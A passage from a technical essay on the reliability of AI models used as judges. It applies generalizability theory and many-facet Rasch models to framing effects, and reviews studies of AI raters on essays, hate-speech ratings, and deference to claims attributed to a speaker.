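0.05 + (0.60 + 0.15 + 0.10)/200 = 0.054

Framing contributes 0.05 of the error variance, or more than 90%. Increasing the number of responses from 200 to 2,000 would only reduce the standard error from 0.233 to 0.225 points, while scoring the original 200 under four framings each would reduce it to about 0.13. But if a company only wants the difference between two chatbots and uses the same framing for both, the shift that framing causes in both chatbots' scores cancels out.

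Calibration also has to stay valid, and a correction that a team measures on one set of responses may not suit the next. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability* trained its essay scorers on exams from 2000 and applied them to exams from 2001. Eρ² barely changed, from 0.773 to 0.769, but Φ fell from 0.763 to 0.533. The scorers still ranked the candidates about as consistently, but their average scores had moved by 1.64 points on a 15-point scale, five times as much as the examiners' marks had, and some types of scorer moved much more than others. The later sample had only 78 candidates, so the exact figures are uncertain.

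### Reliability within a single framing

A team that only ever uses one framing might object that other framings are irrelevant. Framing is then a fixed facet, and as with the fixed questions in Brennan's writing exam, the interaction no longer counts as error. Eρ² for one call becomes:

(0.60 + 0.15) / (0.60 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.88

A researcher would also get this figure by running the same prompt twice and correlating the scores. It correctly measures how well one call predicts the judge's average score in that framing. But most people want to know how good the response is, and they usually have no reason to think that their framing reveals this better than another reasonable one would.

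Brennan, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, treats the step from the narrow question to the broad one as a matter of validity. The share of single-framing score variance that carries over to other framings is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80, and multiplying 0.88 by this share gives the original 0.71.

If the interaction doubled to 0.30, framing would distort individual scores more, yet the single-framing reliability would rise from 0.88 to 0.90. Across framings, Eρ² would fall from 0.71 to 0.60. A high test–retest figure can therefore partly reflect framing sensitivity.

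### The same judge on a different set of responses

Both coefficients compare error with the spread of the responses, so they change when the responses change. Suppose that the 200 responses came from a mixture of weak and strong chatbots, and that the company now uses the judge on answers from its strongest chatbot only. These answers are more alike, and their variance is 0.30 instead of 0.60. If the error components stay the same, Φ for one framing and one call is:

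0.30 / (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.50

Φ has dropped from 0.67 to 0.50 because the differences the judge has to detect are smaller. The judge is as precise as before, with a standard error of 0.55 points.

Conversely, adding some terrible responses to the test set might double the original variance to 1.20, which would raise Φ to 0.80. A company could do this unintentionally by choosing test responses that cover the whole scale. For the same reason, nobody can tell which of two judges is better by comparing coefficients from different sets of responses.

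The coefficients are still useful, since a judge with a standard error of 0.55 points really is less help when the responses are nearly equal in quality. But they need the components or the standard error beside them. Brennan also recommends the ratio of response variance to error variance, which behaves more simply. It is 2 in the original example and falls to 1 when the response variance halves. It rises to 8 with one call at each of four framings, because the error is then a quarter of its former size. (For decisions at a pass mark, Φ has a variant that also takes account of the distance between the mark and the average score.)

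### Estimating the components in practice

The calculation from mean squares can be done in a spreadsheet, but it can produce negative variance estimates. If the interaction mean square had been 0.09 instead of 0.55, the estimated interaction component would have been (0.09 − 0.10)/3 = −0.003. Since a variance can't be negative, the usual explanation is that the true component is zero or very small and the estimate fell slightly below zero by chance. Researchers commonly replace such values with zero.

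A large negative value deserves more attention. Iowa State University lecture notes list two causes, outliers and negatively correlated observations, which can arise, for instance, when observations compete. A judge that scored several responses in one call by ranking them would create such competition, because ranking one response higher pushes another lower.

The main alternative is restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which chooses the variances that make the observed data most probable after allowing for the averages the model must also estimate. The University of South Carolina's *STAT 516 Lec 08 annotated* calls REML the "state of the art". For a model with one random factor and balanced data, the same notes show that REML gives the mean-square estimate when that estimate is positive and zero when it is negative. When it gives zero, REML also re-estimates the residual, whereas setting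 a negative estimate to zero by hand leaves the residual unchanged. REML is especially useful when some calls fail, because the simple mean-square formulas assume the same number of scores in every cell.

Neither method can make up for a shortage of framings. In the example, the interaction estimate has 597 degrees of freedom and the framing estimate has only three. Assuming normally distributed effects, the 95% interval is about 0.13 to 0.17 for the interaction component and about 0.015 to 0.71 for the framing component. Φ for a single call would fall from 0.69 to 0.39 across the framing interval. Twenty framings with the same mean squares for framing and interaction would narrow that interval to about 0.03 to 0.11. Zhu also warns that three wordings leave the estimate imprecise. A study with three or four framings can therefore support fairly firm conclusions about rankings but only loose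 ones about absolute scores.

A coefficient should therefore have an interval. *Knowledge without Wisdom* uses Bayesian estimation to get one. It draws many plausible sets of variance components from the fitted model and calculates the coefficients for each set, so the interval reflects the uncertainty in the components.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

Many judges return a verdict such as pass or fail instead of a score. Researchers can code the verdicts as 1 and 0 and use the same formulas, but the size of the residual then depends on how many borderline responses are in the set, as well as on how erratic the judge is. If a judge passes a response with probability P, the variance of a single verdict is P × (1 − P). This is 0.25 for a borderline response that passes half the time and about 0.05 for one that passes 95% of the time.

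Without repeated calls, the interaction again can't be separated from chance variation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, reports a simulation in which single verdicts badly inflated the estimated interaction and repeated trials corrected it.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of the analysis. Suppose a framing raises the log-odds of passing by 1 logit for every response. A borderline response's chance of passing goes from 50% to 73%, while a clearer one's goes from 95% to 98%. The framing has a general effect and no interaction on the logit scale, but there is an interaction on the probability scale because borderline responses change far more than clear ones.

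Both descriptions are correct but suit different purposes. Components on the probability scale relate directly to how often verdicts will change. Components on the logit scale, which come from a logistic model with random effects, more cleanly separate a uniform shift in leniency from a response-specific one. But reliability on the logit scale leaves out the noise of single verdicts, and Stanford AIMS Lab describes it as an idealized figure that real yes-or-no data cannot reach.

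Scores from 1 to 5 have a milder form of the problem, because calculating a variance assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. According to the chapter, this assumption is usually defensible when there are five or more categories that are about evenly spaced.

### A G study of AP Chinese essays

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) ran a full G study with AI raters in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*. The tasks came from AP Chinese, an American exam that can earn high-school students college credit. Thirty college students of Mandarin each wrote two stories based on pictures and two email replies, making 120 essays. Two trained human raters and seven AI models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored every essay from 0 to 6. The models received the scoring rubric and sample essays with scores.

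The object of measurement was the student, and tasks and raters were random facets. The two types of task were fixed, because every version of the exam would include both. These are the main components for the overall scores:

| Component | Human, stories | AI, stories | Human, emails | AI, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.345 |
| Rater | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
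| Student × task | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.297 | 0.433 |
| Student × rater | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Task × rater | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.004 | 0.188 |
| Student × task × rater, with residual | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |

The AI models differed less than the humans in average severity, but the value in the last row is more than four times as large for the models in both types of task. The models disagreed about particular essays in ways that neither the student nor the task explains. Each combination of student, task and rater has only one score, so some of this disagreement may be chance.

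The email column also shows that a rater component of zero can be misleading. (Song and colleagues replaced negative estimates with zero, so the original estimate may have been slightly negative.) The models were equally severe on average over the two email tasks, but the task-by-rater component of 0.188 means that some were stricter on one task and others on the other. Only Φ counts this variance as error. For one rater and one email, the published components give a Φ of about 0.44 for the humans and 0.25 for the models.

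For the D study, Song and colleagues averaged the scores over both task types. With two tasks of each type, Eρ² was 0.81 for two human raters and 0.71 for two AI raters. A single human rater would need at least four tasks of each type to reach 0.80, and a third rater added little.

The study also compared this approach with the usual correlation between raters, which treats the task as fixed. For emails, that correlation was 0.85 for humans and 0.65 for AI. When the task was also treated as random, the coefficients fell to 0.54 and 0.29.

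Combining human and AI raters gave mixed results. Average scores from one human and two models were more reliable than those from three models. For emails, though, adding a second model to one human and one model made the average less reliable. Every rater had equal weight, so the extra model raised the AI share of the score from half to two-thirds.

These estimates come from only thirty students and two tasks of each type, and much stronger models have since replaced all seven in the study. The study also gave each model one set of instructions for each task, so it did not vary framing.

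## Many-facet Rasch models and the shift in a judge's severity

A variance component gives the typical size of a framing effect. A team choosing a prompt also needs to know which framing makes the judge harsher, and by how much. A many-facet Rasch model shows this by estimating a separate number, in logits, for each framing, judge and criterion.

### From pass or fail to ordered scores

The simplest version has two outcomes. If a judge passes or fails a response on one criterion:

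log odds of a pass = quality − criterion difficulty

A response with a quality of 0.8 logits has log odds of 0.8 of passing a criterion with a difficulty of 0. This equals odds of about 2.2 to 1, or a 69% chance of passing. On a criterion with a difficulty of 0.8, the chance would be 50%.

A strict judge lowers the odds in the same way as a hard criterion, and so does an unfavorable framing. Each becomes another term to subtract:

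log odds of a pass = quality − criterion difficulty − judge severity − framing effect

A positive framing effect makes the judge harsher, and a negative one makes it more lenient.

Scores with more than two levels need one more term. The Rasch model compares each category, k, with the one just below it:

log (P(k) / P(k−1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − judge severity − framing effect − threshold(k)

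The threshold is the extra difficulty of getting from one category to the next. Suppose scores run from 1 to 4 and the thresholds for 2, 3 and 4 are −1, 0 and 1. If a response has 0.8 logits left after the other subtractions, its log odds are 1.8 for a 2 rather than a 1, 0.8 for a 3 rather than a 2, and −0.2 for a 4 rather than a 3. The four scores then have probabilities of 3%, 19%, 43% and 35%, and the average score is 3.09.

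### Four framings in logits

Here are invented estimates for four framings, each with a standard error of 0.1. The response is again at 0.8 logits before the framing effect.

| Framing | Effect (logits) | Chance of passing | Average score from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 79% | 3.39 |
| B | −0.1 | 71% | 3.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 65% | 2.96 |
| D | 0.4 | 60% | 2.81 |

Moving from framing A to framing D lowers every response by 0.9 logits, which divides its odds of passing by about 2.5. The drop in points depends on the response. This one loses 0.58 points, but an excellent response at 4 logits would lose only 0.04 because its score is already close to the maximum. A team that tested framings only on excellent responses could easily miss the effect.

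Some of the spread among the four estimates is estimation error. Their variance is 0.153, and the squared standard error is 0.01, so the variance corrected for error is about 0.14. Dividing this by the uncorrected variance gives the separation reliability:

0.143 / 0.153 = 0.93

Separation reliability is the share of the variance in a set of estimates that is not due to estimation error. A high value is good for responses, because it means the scores distinguish them reliably, but bad for framings, because it means they are not interchangeable. In the German exam analyzed in the Council of Europe chapter, the separation reliability of the 18 raters was 0.98. Despite extensive training, their severities spanned 4.64 logits, almost a third of the range of the examinees' proficiency.

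Even for responses, a high separation reliability shows only that the judges can tell them apart, possibly on the wrong grounds. Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight humans and another to ratings by 17 fairly small AI judges. The separation reliability of the summaries was 0.86 for the humans and 0.95 for the AI judges, but the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37.

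Separation reliability also depends on the amount of data. If the framing effects were a tenth as large, with standard errors of 0.01, reliability would still be 0.93, although the chance of passing would vary only between 68% and 70%. Calls to an AI judge are cheap, so a large study could get high reliability from trivial effects. The range of the effects in logits or points shows whether they are large enough to matter.

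### Judges that react differently to the same framing

The framing effects above are averages over judges. If some judges react more strongly than others, the Rasch model needs an interaction:

log (P(k) / P(k−1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − judge severity − framing effect − judge-by-framing term − threshold(k)

Suppose framing D lowers a response's log-odds of passing by 0.4 logits on average, but the extra term is 0.3 for Judge 1 and −0.3 for Judge 2. The framing then lowers the log-odds by 0.7 logits with Judge 1 and 0.1 with Judge 2. If the two judges are otherwise equally severe, the response at 0.8 logits passes 52% of the time with Judge 1 and 67% with Judge 2.

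Measurement researchers call this differential rater functioning, a change in a rater's severity across conditions or groups that the other facets do not explain. They usually test whether examiners are harsher on men or women, or become stricter over time. Framing can be tested in the same way. With only one judge, however, researchers cannot separate the judge's own reaction from the framing's general effect.

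Dividing each interaction term by its standard error gives a t value, and analysts often flag values above 2 or below -2. In the German exam, 10 of the 54 combinations of rater and criterion were flagged, whereas chance alone would produce two or three. Individual raters were therefore strict on one criterion and lenient on another. A study with three judges and 36 presentations has 108 judge-by-framing terms, so about five would be flagged even if every judge reacted identically.

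An analyst can also estimate how each framing affects the score of each response, but usually has very little data for each estimate. In the German exam, Rater 05 gave one examinee a total of 12 points on three criteria, while the Rasch model predicted 9.1. The estimated interaction was 3.57 logits, with a standard error of 1.16.

### Choosing the zero point

The model has an identification problem because adding 1 logit to the quality of every response and the severity of every judge would leave all the predictions unchanged. The scores can determine only differences, so an analyst has to choose the zero point. The usual solution, which the Council of Europe chapter follows, sets the average severity and the average criterion difficulty to zero, makes the thresholds sum to zero, and leaves the quality estimates free. A framing facet would also need an average of zero.

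A judge's severity is relative to the other judges in the study. *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) compares two human raters with ten language models, all now old. The 120 AP Chinese texts were apparently the same ones that Song, Lee and Jiao used in their G study. For the overall scores, severity ranged from −0.81 for one of the humans to 1.25 for Gemini 2.0, with standard errors of 0.11. Gemini 2.0 was severe compared with the eleven other raters, but its severity would be near zero in a panel of equally severe models.

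The same applies to framings. If the example study added a fifth framing with an effect of 1.0 logits on the original scale, the five effects would average 0.2. Recentering would move framing C from 0.2 to 0 and framing D from 0.4 to 0.2. The gaps between framings would not change, so they are safer to report than the individual values.

Anchoring gives the severity estimates a more useful reference point, the scale set by human raters. The analyst first estimates response quality and criterion difficulty from human scores, then keeps those values fixed while estimating the AI judges' severity. Any bias the human raters share also becomes part of the scale.

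The design also has to link the judges to each other. According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, the method uses only the observed scores and does not require filling in missing ones. But if Judge 1 scores 100 responses and Judge 2 scores a different 100, low scores from Judge 2 could mean that the judge is strict or that the responses are weak. A few dozen responses scored by both judges would link them. Framings need to be linked in the same way, with some responses appearing under more than one framing.

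With a linked design, an analyst can calculate a fair average, which is the score a response would get from a judge of average severity. In the German exam, two raters usually marked each essay, and replacing their plain average with the fair average would have changed the final level of 53 examinees, or 17%. A company could adjust for framing in the same way, but only if each framing shifts all responses by about the same number of logits.

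### Checking the fit

Fit statistics show whether the scores behave as the Rasch model predicts. Each score has a residual, the difference between the observed score and the expected one. Suppose a response has a 95% chance of passing and the judge fails it. The residual is −0.95, and dividing it by the verdict's standard deviation of 0.218 gives a standardized residual of −4.36. Its square is 19, compared with an expected value of 1.

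Outfit is the unweighted average of these squares for one judge, criterion or framing. A single square of 19 among 100 verdicts raises outfit from 1 to 1.18 if the other squares average 1. Infit weights each square by the variance of the verdict, so a response with a 95% chance of passing gets about a fifth of the weight of one with a 50% chance. This makes infit less sensitive than outfit to a rare, large error and more sensitive to many smaller ones.

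For both statistics, values above 1 mean the scores are more erratic than expected, and values below 1 mean they are more predictable. A common acceptable range is 0.5 to 1.5, and a stricter one is 0.7 to 1.3.

If a framing lowers every response by 0.4 logits, its framing term accounts for the change and the fit stays good. If the framing raises some responses and lowers others, the residuals grow and infit rises. A framing with an effect near zero and a high infit is therefore worth examining further.

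A rater's fit also depends on the other raters in the panel. In the study by Jiao and colleagues, three of the older models had infit values above 1.3 for the overall scores, while the two human raters had 0.58 and 0.60. The researchers suggest that the humans' values are low because they may have avoided the ends of the scale. But infit values tend to average about 1, because the size of a logit adjusts to the overall noise in the data, and the twelve values in this study average 0.99. A steady rater in a panel of mostly erratic judges will therefore have an infit well below 1, so the humans may instead have been more consistent than the models.

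Cong and colleagues called a judgment hard if its average residual was above the median for its group. When judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, 75% of the judgments were hard for the AI judges and 51% for the humans. But on coherence, 35% were hard for the AI judges and 57% for the humans.

A final check is whether the thresholds rise from one category to the next, as they normally should. If a three-point scale has thresholds of 0.5 for a 2 and −0.5 for a 3, a response at 0 logits has a 38% chance of a 1, a 23% chance of a 2 and a 38% chance of a 3. With these thresholds, 2 is never the most likely score, whatever the response's quality. The Rasch model allows such disordered thresholds, but they suggest that the judge is not using the categories as intended. The usual remedy is to merge neighboring categories.

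### Nine AI judges on a human scale

*Rating the Raters*, published in August 2026, applies most of these tools to nine language models. Sachdeva and Boudol used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people had rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, ranging from the comment's general sentiment to whether it calls for genocide. The corpus's creators had built the scale with a Rasch model, so it already provided a human baseline for comparison with the models.

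The scale measures hatefulness, so a severe rater is one who is slow to call a comment hateful. On 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations, all nine models were less severe than the median person. GPT-5.4 was the closest, at −0.18 logits, and Llama 3.3 70B was the furthest, at −1.27, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers were about three times those of GPT-5.4. Across a larger group of 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with a general index of capability, so the more capable models were usually slower to flag a comment.

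Adding a rater-by-question term showed that the models' difference from humans varied by question. Of the 90 terms, 30 were statistically significant. All nine models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general severity predicted, but most were more reluctant than predicted to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. About 88% of both humans and models agreed that one comment about violence against disabled people was violent, but 75% of the humans also considered it genocidal, compared with 11% of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the most serious questions more literally.

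They also fitted a scale to the models' ratings alone, using 5,990 comments. It ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92, but the thresholds for the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide were badly disordered. The models still agreed fairly well on the violence question (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), so an agreement check alone would not have revealed the problem with the answer categories.

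In the test closest to a framing study, Sachdeva and Boudol moved the genocide question to first place and the sentiment question to eighth, then re-estimated each model's severity. Most models became more severe, but the change was statistically significant only for the four least capable of the nine: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. For these four, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers fell by a factor of between 1.31 and 1.84. GPT-OSS 120B had the largest drop, which would reduce a 50% chance of choosing the more hateful answer to 35%.

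This is good evidence that presentation can shift an AI judge's severity, because the comments were the same in both conditions. Order was not the only difference, though, since the published prompts include an example in the dehumanization question only in the original order. That seems unlikely to explain a shift across all ten questions. Asking the questions one at a time left most severities roughly unchanged, although MiniMax M2.5 moved from −0.40 to −1.03.

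The last analysis tested whether severity depended on the group that a comment targeted, and 82 of 126 interaction terms were significant. All nine models were more likely than expected to flag comments about Muslims, while most were less likely than expected to flag comments about gay people. In general, the more capable models were less likely than expected to flag comments about Black people, and the less capable models were more likely to.

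These results are harder to interpret than the question-order result because the comments differ from group to group, and "expected" means expected from the human scale. The terms show where the models and the human raters disagree, but they can't establish which side is biased.

The study covers only one subject, and each model rated each comment once in each condition. Sachdeva and Boudol argue that repeated calls would probably not have increased the standard errors much, because there were so many comments. But the severity and question-order results come from the set of only 70 comments.

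### Repeated calls and false precision

Winsteps describes each rater in the many-facet model as an independent expert rather than a "scoring machine". The calculation therefore treats every score as new evidence. Repeated calls to an AI judge do not fit this description, because the same model reads the same text each time and can repeat a mistake.

Suppose the judge in the four-framing example always gives the same score to the same input, and someone runs every call four times and enters all the scores as separate observations. The reported standard errors would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, and the separation reliability of the framings would rise from 0.93 to 0.98, although the extra scores contain no new information.

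*The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) describes this problem for human raters. As more raters mark the same few answers, the many-facet model's estimate of the student's ability appears more and more precise, even though the student has answered no further questions. In simulations the paper cites, two raters per answer were enough to make the standard errors too small. A company comparing chatbots would have the same problem if it scored ten answers from each chatbot a thousand times.

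The hierarchical rater model has two steps. First, the student's ability and the question's difficulty determine an ideal rating for each answer, which is the score an unbiased and perfectly consistent rater would give. Then each real rater gives a score near the ideal one, depending on the rater's bias and inconsistency. For example, if an answer's ideal rating is 3, a rater with a bias of −0.3 points and a spread of 0.5 would give it a 3 about 67% of the time and a 2 about 30% of the time. More ratings of an answer help identify its ideal rating, but the number of answers still limits what anyone can learn about the student.

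Patz and colleagues tested both models on simulated scores from 500 students, five questions and three raters. The true variance in ability was 4. The many-facet model estimated 3.32, with a 95% interval from 2.82 to 3.89, which excludes the true value. The hierarchical model estimated 4.25, with an interval from 3.12 to 5.40. But they had generated the data from the hierarchical model, which gave it an advantage.

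To study framing with this approach, a researcher could let the judge's bias and spread depend on the framing, since the second step allows such conditions. The main drawback is complexity. Uto and Ueno argue in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation* that every additional answer needs its own ideal rating, which makes accurate estimation harder. A simpler option is to keep the ordinary many-facet model but calculate its standard errors by resampling whole responses, each with all of its scores, so that duplicate calls don't make the estimates look more precise than they are.

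### When a framing blurs the judge's distinctions

The many-facet model assumes that a framing moves every response by the same number of logits. But a framing might instead make the judge worse at telling good responses from bad ones. Suppose a good response at 2 logits normally passes 88% of the time and a bad one at −2 logits passes 12%. If a confusing framing halves the log odds, the rates become 73% and 27%.

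The average pass rate is 50% in both cases, so the framing effect would be zero even though the judge has become much less useful. If most of the test responses were good, the pass rate would fall and the framing would appear harsher in the many-facet model, while if most were bad, it would appear more lenient. Infit could reveal the problem, but the framing effect alone would be misleading.

Uto and Ueno's generalized model adds a multiplier for each rater's consistency, and gives each rater separate thresholds. In simplified form:

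log (P(k) / P(k−1)) = consistency × (quality − difficulty − severity − the rater's own threshold(k))

A framing study could give each framing a multiplier too. The confusing framing above would have a multiplier of 0.5 and no change in severity. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) takes a similar approach with a related model, treating each version of a prompt, such as a paraphrase or one with a typo, as a test item with its own thresholds and power to separate good responses from bad ones.

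The benefit depends on how erratic the raters are. Uto and Ueno simulated ten raters and made some of them inconsistent and prone to overusing two categories. With two such raters, estimated and true ability correlated at 0.988 in the generalized model and 0.982 in a many-facet model with separate thresholds for each rater. With six, the correlations were 0.977 and 0.955. Estimating the extra terms also requires more data, and including them can make the estimates worse if the raters don't differ in these ways.

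Many Rasch researchers would object to the multiplier on principle. When every framing has the same multiplier, a single number describes the gap between two framings for every response. Once the multipliers differ, the gap depends on the response, and one framing can be harsher on good responses but more lenient on bad ones. In the Rasch tradition, poor fit is a reason to examine the judge or the rubric rather than to change the equation. The multiplier is still useful to a team choosing a framing, though. I would fit the simpler model first, add multipliers if the fit is poor, and then report the framing's effect at the pass mark, where it influences the most decisions.

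### Comparing the two methods

| Question | Generalizability theory | Many-facet Rasch model |
|---|---|---|
| How much do framings typically shift the scores? | Framing component, in squared points | Variance of the framing effects, in squared logits |
| Which judge reacts to which framing? | Only the overall size of the interaction | A separate term for each pair |
| Does framing change the ranking of responses? | Response-by-framing component | Poor fit, or one term for each response and framing |
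| How reliable would a different design be? | D study | No direct equivalent |
| What would a response score with an average judge? | No standard adjustment | Fair average |

Generalizability theory suits a team that plans to sample its framings, because it treats the tested framings as a sample from a larger set and predicts how many the team needs. The many-facet model suits a team with a short list of specific framings, or one whose judges have each scored different responses. Winsteps makes a similar distinction in human testing. Medical boards, which make pass–fail decisions about individuals, often use the many-facet model. Administrators of school exams mostly want to confirm that random variation is small, and generalizability theory is enough for that.

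Both methods can be applied to the same data, as Sunkavalli did with the AI-scored essays. Most judges were consistent from call to call, but in all five comparisons between versions of a model, severity shifted by more than chance would explain. The largest shift was 133 points on the 1,000-point scale. A correction for severity may therefore stop being valid when the provider updates the model.

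For a framing study, I would estimate the variance components first. If the framing component is large, the team can use the many-facet model to identify the framings responsible, then drop them or adjust the scores. If the response-by-framing component is large instead, averaging over several framings will help more than adjusting for severity.

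## Judging a statement, a speaker or a narrator

*DialDefer*, by Rabbani and colleagues, compares how AI judges check the same claims from conversations when they are presented as bare statements and when they are presented as something a person said. The results show a many-facet framing effect in real data, as well as an interaction that an average would hide.

### The same answer as a statement and as a reply

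One of the test questions asks what happens if you watch a pot of water on the stove. In the statement version, the judge reads that "the correct answer" to this question is that the water will never boil, and decides whether the statement is correct. In the speaker version, Speaker 1 asks the question, Speaker 2 says the water will never boil, and the judge decides whether Speaker 2 is correct. Both versions also appear with the right answer, so each item produces four prompts.

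The items come from nine existing datasets and a new one from Reddit:

| Dataset | Content | Items |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 790 |
| HaluEval | Questions with errors made up by language models | 300 |
| PlausibleQA | Questions with plausible wrong answers | 300 |
| BBQ | Social stereotypes | 300 |
| SocialIQA | Everyday social situations | 300 |
| AMQA | Medical exam questions | 240 |
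| HARP | Math competition problems | 300 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 134 |
| AdvisorQA | Advice from Reddit | 300 |
| r/AIO | Real arguments between two people | 280 |

The preprint of January 2026 tested four judges. These are its main results, averaged over the ten domains:

| Judge | Deference score | Accuracy change, false claims | Accuracy change, true claims | Average accuracy, statement → speaker |
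|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +33.8 | −18.0 | +15.8 | 60.4% → 59.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +29.5 | −15.7 | +13.7 | 62.4% → 61.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | +9.0 | −5.5 | +3.5 | 63.6% → 62.6% |
| GPT-4o | −1.1 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 69.6% → 67.6% |

Qwen became much better at recognizing true claims and much worse at rejecting false ones. But average accuracy never moved by more than 2 points, so a team that checked only accuracy would conclude that the framing hardly matters. Rabbani and colleagues' July 2026 conference version added a fifth judge, and the average absolute score across the five was 15.9.

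### What the deference score measures

The deference score in that table is the Dialogic Deference Score (DDS):

DDS = change in accuracy on true claims − change in accuracy on false claims

On true claims, accuracy is the rate at which the judge endorses them. On false claims, it is 100% minus that rate, so a fall in accuracy is an equal rise in endorsement. The formula therefore becomes:

DDS = change in endorsement of true claims + change in endorsement of false claims

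This is twice the mean change in the endorsement rate. Qwen's score of 33.8 means that it endorsed 16.9 percentage points more claims when a speaker made them. The change in average accuracy is half the difference between the two endorsement changes, so it stays near zero when both rates rise by similar amounts.

Rabbani and colleagues illustrate the score with a judge whose endorsement of true claims rises from 60% to 75%, and of false claims from 20% to 35%. Its DDS is 30, and its accuracy is 70% in both framings. The conversion to logits below is my own calculation, not theirs:

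| | Statement | Speaker | Shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims endorsed | 60% (0.41 logits) | 75% (1.10 logits) | 0.69 |
| False claims endorsed | 20% (−1.39 logits) | 35% (−0.62 logits) | 0.77 |

Both shifts are about 0.7 logits. If the speaker framing simply made the judge 0.73 logits more lenient, the new rates would be 76% and 34%, almost the same as in the example. A single change in severity therefore explains nearly all of the pattern, and the judge is about as good at telling true statements from false ones as before.

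Real judges can come just as close. An earlier study, by Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *From Fact to Judgment*, made the same comparison with five fairly small models on TruthfulQA's 790 questions. I have again calculated the logits from the published percentages:

| Judge | True claims endorsed | False claims endorsed | Shift, true | Shift, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.2% → 75.1% | 19.7% → 32.7% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
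| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6% → 75.4% | 9.6% → 21.5% | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% → 84.4% | 24.1% → 35.6% | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0% → 37.0% | 20.3% → 22.2% | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3% → 25.7% | 16.5% → 14.5% | −0.28 | −0.15 |

The two shifts are similar within each judge but differ between judges. Three judges became clearly more lenient, one barely changed, and Llama 3.1 8B became a little harsher. A many-facet model of these data therefore needs a judge-by-framing term rather than a single framing effect for all five judges.

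Equal shifts in the overall rates don't show that every claim moved by the same amount. In *DialDefer*, when TruthfulQA answers were attributed to a speaker, Qwen accepted 188 wrong answers it had rejected as statements, but it also rejected 17 right answers it had accepted. A uniform increase in leniency can't explain the 17 rejections. The study reports no repeated calls, so we can't tell whether they reflect an interaction between framing and response or just chance.

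### GPT-4o's opposite shifts in science and social judgment

GPT-4o's overall DDS of −1.1 looks like good news, but the results for separate domains are very different. Here are six of the ten, again with my own conversion to logits:

| Domain | True claims endorsed | False claims endorsed | DDS | Shift, true | Shift, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 70.9% → 41.8% | 52.2% → 28.4% | −53.0 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
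| HARP (math) | 67.7% → 44.7% | 59.0% → 35.3% | −46.7 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 56.7% → 58.3% | 14.0% → 13.7% | +1.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 95.3% → 97.0% | 15.7% → 23.0% | +9.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AdvisorQA (advice) | 61.0% → 65.3% | 48.3% → 56.7% | +12.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| r/AIO (arguments) | 39.3% → 53.9% | 29.6% → 72.9% | +57.9 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

GPT-4o became much harsher on speakers in science and math and much more lenient in the Reddit arguments. These large effects cancel in the overall score, which is the plain average of the ten domains. Weighting every item equally instead gives an average of +2.1, so the sign of the overall score depends on the mix of questions.

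A Rasch model that had only a framing effect would miss this. It needs one more term:

log odds of endorsement = plausibility − judge severity − framing effect − framing-by-domain term

Plausibility, meaning how acceptable the claim seems to judges in general, replaces quality here. For GPT-4o, the framing effect averages about 0.01 logits over the ten domains, while the framing-by-domain terms have a standard deviation of about 0.7. The term would be roughly +1.1 for graduate science, where the speaker framing makes the judge harsher, and −1.2 for Reddit. Because the pattern also differs between judges (Gemma and Qwen became more lenient in all ten domains), a model of all four judges would need separate domain terms for each judge.

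The table also shows a weakness of the DDS. AdvisorQA has a higher DDS than BBQ but a smaller shift in logits. GPT-4o endorsed 95% of the true BBQ claims when they were presented as statements, so there was little room for that rate to rise. Comparisons between domains are therefore safer in logits.

### What the Reddit arguments add

On Reddit's r/AmIOverreacting forum, people post screenshots of a conversation and ask whether they are overreacting. Rabbani and colleagues replaced first-person words with speaker labels, then added a verdict on the other party, either "Speaker 1 is overreacting" or the opposite. They presented the verdict either as a bare statement or as the words of Speaker 2, the original poster.

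Every judge had its highest or second-highest DDS here, and Gemma's reached +87. Rabbani and colleagues conclude that artificial benchmarks underestimate the effect in real conversations. They may be right, but the evidence from this part of the study is weaker because of how they obtained the reference verdicts. They took verdicts from the top-rated comments on whether the *poster* was overreacting, then reversed them to get verdicts on the other person. They acknowledge that sometimes both people overreact, or neither does.

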